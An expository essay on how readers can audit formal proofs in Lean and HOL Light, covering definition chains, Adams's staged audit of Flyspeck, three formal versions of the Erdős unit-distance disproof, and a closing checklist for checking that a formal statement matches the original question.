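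Kepler's conjecture is old and elementary. More recent mathematics usually needs more definitions. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, describes a statement of intermediate size. The "quality" of a list of integers is log m / log R, where m is the largest absolute value in the list and R is the product of the different primes that divide any of its members. For 1, 8 and −9, m is 9 and R is 2 · 3 = 6, so the quality is about 1.23. Ramaekers's conjecture concerns lists of n integers that add up to 0, under two further conditions. Its Lean version takes one short line:

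```
quality (ramaekersTuples n) = 1
```

To understand the formal statement, a reader has to look up `quality` and `ramaekersTuples`, which depend on four more definitions in the same project. One of them relies on Mathlib's convention for the logarithm of a negative number.

One rough way to compare statements is to count the definitions that come from the project itself and not from a standard library:

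| Theorem | Project's own definitions behind the statement |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | None |
| Kepler conjecture | One, `packing` |
| Disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture | Six |
| Guu's theorem about the Monster | Many, in two repositories |

This count excludes the library's definitions, which can form long chains. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs little beyond whole numbers and powers. A statement in modern algebraic geometry might mention a Hopf algebra, which Mathlib builds from algebras, coalgebras and tensor products, each with further definitions below it. Nobody seems to have published counts of these complete chains.

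Few readers will trace a chain of definitions all the way down, and Pollack didn't expect them to. He hoped mathematicians would build shared libraries whose definitions become trustworthy because many people use them. New definitions don't have that advantage. Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an early Lean project on research mathematics, writing the theorem statements was difficult in itself because the definitions were new.

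Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to audit for its size because a reader can independently write out the final statement in one line. Mathematicians supplied that statement, and it contains none of the theory used in the proof. Tan reports that the proof took 11 days and essentially follows Andrew Wiles's approach from 1995.

### Five minutes with a counterexample

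An expert can check a statement quickly when all its definitions are familiar. In a group with four elements, the fourth power of every element is the identity. About 60 years ago, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the corresponding rule holds for group schemes, which are geometric versions of groups. Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, describes how OpenAI's model Sol found a group scheme of order 4 that breaks the rule. Buzzard declined to read the 12-page argument and asked for a Lean version, and four hours later he received a 1,076-line file written by Claude Fable.

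He first scanned the file for code that might damage his computer. He then confirmed in less than five minutes, without needing to follow the argument, that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that it stated the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled.

Buzzard needed only five minutes partly because he knows both Mathlib and the subject. The Lean file uses Hopf algebras, while Grothendieck's question is about group schemes. A reader who couldn't translate between the two could confirm that the proof compiled but not that it answered the question.

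Another case from the same month shows why that last comparison matters. Buzzard had asked two language models to write an exposition of the theory of finite flat group schemes. A formalization tool from the company Logos then found an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims. The counterexample was correct, but it revealed nothing new about group schemes because the exposition had described a standard construction wrongly.

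### Auditing a proof in pieces

Adams proposes that someone with no stake in a large formal proof should audit it in three stages: run the original files, move the proof into a trusted system, and examine the resulting theorem, its axioms and its definitions. The auditor should assume that the authors may have cheated. Some Flyspeck contributors had a motive to cheat, because the project paid them a cash bounty for each of about 700 lemmas.

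To show that reading the files is a poor substitute for exporting the proof to another system, Adams altered one of the lemmas printed in his own paper. He changed a square to a fourth power, which made the lemma false, and HOL Light still accepted it. He did this by calling `eval`, a function in Flyspeck's own code that could turn ordinary data into a theorem. An auditor could easily overlook the call, because the name `eval` occurs more than 30 other times in the project for unrelated purposes. Exporting the proof would have exposed the change, because the altered file fails at that step.

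Adams tried the method on the main part of Flyspeck, which took about six hours to import into HOL Zero, a small system designed for checking other systems' proofs. HOL Zero showed no extra axioms and the same final theorem as HOL Light. But that theorem establishes the Kepler conjecture only under the assumptions that a classification of certain graphs is complete and two large collections of inequalities are true. Flyspeck proves these assumptions elsewhere, partly in about 600 separate HOL Light sessions and partly in Isabelle. Adams read only the theorem's conclusion because the assumptions expand into enormous formulas. He didn't consider his audit independent because he had worked on Flyspeck.

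### Three formal versions of the unit-distance disproof

Hypotheses also determined what the first formal version of a major AI result proved. Let ν(n) be the largest number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for some constant C, ν(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n). An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The argument depends on deep number theory, so a formal proof adds more than it did for the Jacobian conjecture, whose counterexample Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* calls quick to check. Three formal versions appeared within about five weeks:

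| Authors | Date | What Lean accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Intelligence's Aleph | May 28 | The full result, assuming two theorems from number theory |
| Claude, Aristotle and Codex | June 11 | A weaker result, without assumptions |
| Boris Alexeev, with Sol | June 26 | The full result, without assumptions |

According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), Aleph's proof has 33,087 lines and assumes two textbook theorems that Mathlib lacks. An earlier draft assumed about 30. The tool comparator certified the proof with two kernels, but it couldn't check whether the assumed theorems matched the textbooks. Eight named mathematicians, five from outside the company, reviewed the statements. Buzzard found errors in how Aleph's first attempt stated the assumed theorems, and Aleph corrected them.

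A small error in an assumption can make a theorem vacuous. One of the two theorems concerns finite groups whose size is a power of a prime. If such a group is nontrivial, then d² < 4r, where d is the number of generators it needs and r measures the number of relations between them. If someone left out the word "nontrivial", the assumption would include the false claim 0 < 0, because the group with one element has d = 0 and r = 0. The theorem proved from this assumption would then be vacuous, but comparator would still accept its proof.

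**A weaker theorem.** *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a page in Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a proof that three AI systems wrote in one working day. The proof shows that for every C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1, which is exactly the negation of what Erdős conjectured in 1946. But the benchmark lean-eval requires a stronger theorem, that for some fixed δ > 0, n^(1 + δ) pairs are possible.

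Unlike a fixed δ, C/log log n shrinks as n grows, though very slowly. For C = 1, it is about 0.18 when n is 10¹⁰⁰ and about 0.07 when n has a million digits. It eventually falls below any fixed δ, so the benchmark's version implies the weaker one. The weaker theorem doesn't imply the benchmark's version, because it leaves open whether the exponent tends to 1.

The page explains this difference, but someone who saw only the title could reasonably believe that the proof solved the benchmark problem, just as the headlines about Erdős Problem 124 and the Navier–Stokes equations could lead readers to think of a different question from the one solved. The proof also has a separate comparator check whose trusted statement imports only Mathlib. The proof uses two other libraries for its number theory, but a reader can ignore them because they don't affect what the statement means.

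**The full theorem.** Alexeev's version has no extra assumptions. Buzzard reports that it is 1.2 million lines long, compared with 2.3 million for Mathlib, and that Sol wrote it in three weeks. He didn't trust the generated code and ran it in a sandbox. The proof is about 36 times as long as Aleph's, but a reader has less to check because the extra lines replace the two number-theory assumptions, the part of the statement where Buzzard had found errors.

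### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a proof makes people more confident in a theorem only after the mathematical community has worked through it by reading and discussing it, finding other arguments and using the result. In passages that Pollack quotes, they wrote that machine-checked proofs "cannot acquire credibility gradually" and that people believe them "as a pure act of faith, or not at all."

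Pollack accepts the first point and rejects the second. Different people can check the same formal proof with different programs and discuss whether its statement is right, so confidence in it can grow gradually too. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, adds that some formal proofs are readable, especially those written in languages designed for readability, such as Isabelle's Isar. He also thinks a machine is much harder to convince than a knowledgeable mathematician.

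However, in a mailing-list discussion begun by Makarius (2016), Adams objected that a readable file doesn't help much when highly automated steps do most of the proving, as in large parts of Flyspeck. The same objection applies to 1.2 million generated lines.

The events of 2026 support Pollack on the main point. Buzzard's corrections to Aleph's assumptions came from the kind of reading that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind and made the result more credible. But this reading covered only the statements. People who work through an ordinary proof may also learn a method from it or notice that it proves more than its author claimed, and a kernel's acceptance of a proof provides neither benefit.

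In a related complaint, Tan argues that developers of formal proofs written with language models care only about whether the target theorem is true, and that the resulting definitions are too idiosyncratic and disorganized for anyone to build on. Such definitions don't make a theorem less certain if they occur only in its proof, but a reader has to decipher any that occur in its statement to know what the theorem means.

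### A reader's checklist

The Lean Language Reference warns that even after comparator accepts a proof, the trusted statement may still contain a mistake or mislead its reader. The following checklist therefore starts with the informal question, because a reader who has seen the formal version may unconsciously adapt the question to fit it. The automatic checks come next because they are quick, and the slower reading comes last.

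| Step | What to do | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the question in ordinary language, including which version of it matters. | The theorem answers the question. |
| 2 | Write the formal statement in a clean file that imports only a trusted library, then run comparator. | The statement on the screen is the one that the machine checked. |
| 3 | Confirm that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. | The logic is consistent, with nothing harmful added. |
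| 4 | Check the proof again with an up-to-date second checker that shares as little code as possible with the first. | The checker implements the logic. |
| 5 | Read every definition that is not from the trusted library, and prove a few simple facts about each. | The definitions mean what the reader thinks. |
| 6 | Look for hypotheses that the original question doesn't have, and find an example that satisfies all the hypotheses together. | The theorem answers the question and is not vacuous. |
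| 7 | Ask a specialist who had no part in the proof to compare the statement with the original source. | The theorem answers the question that its author meant. |
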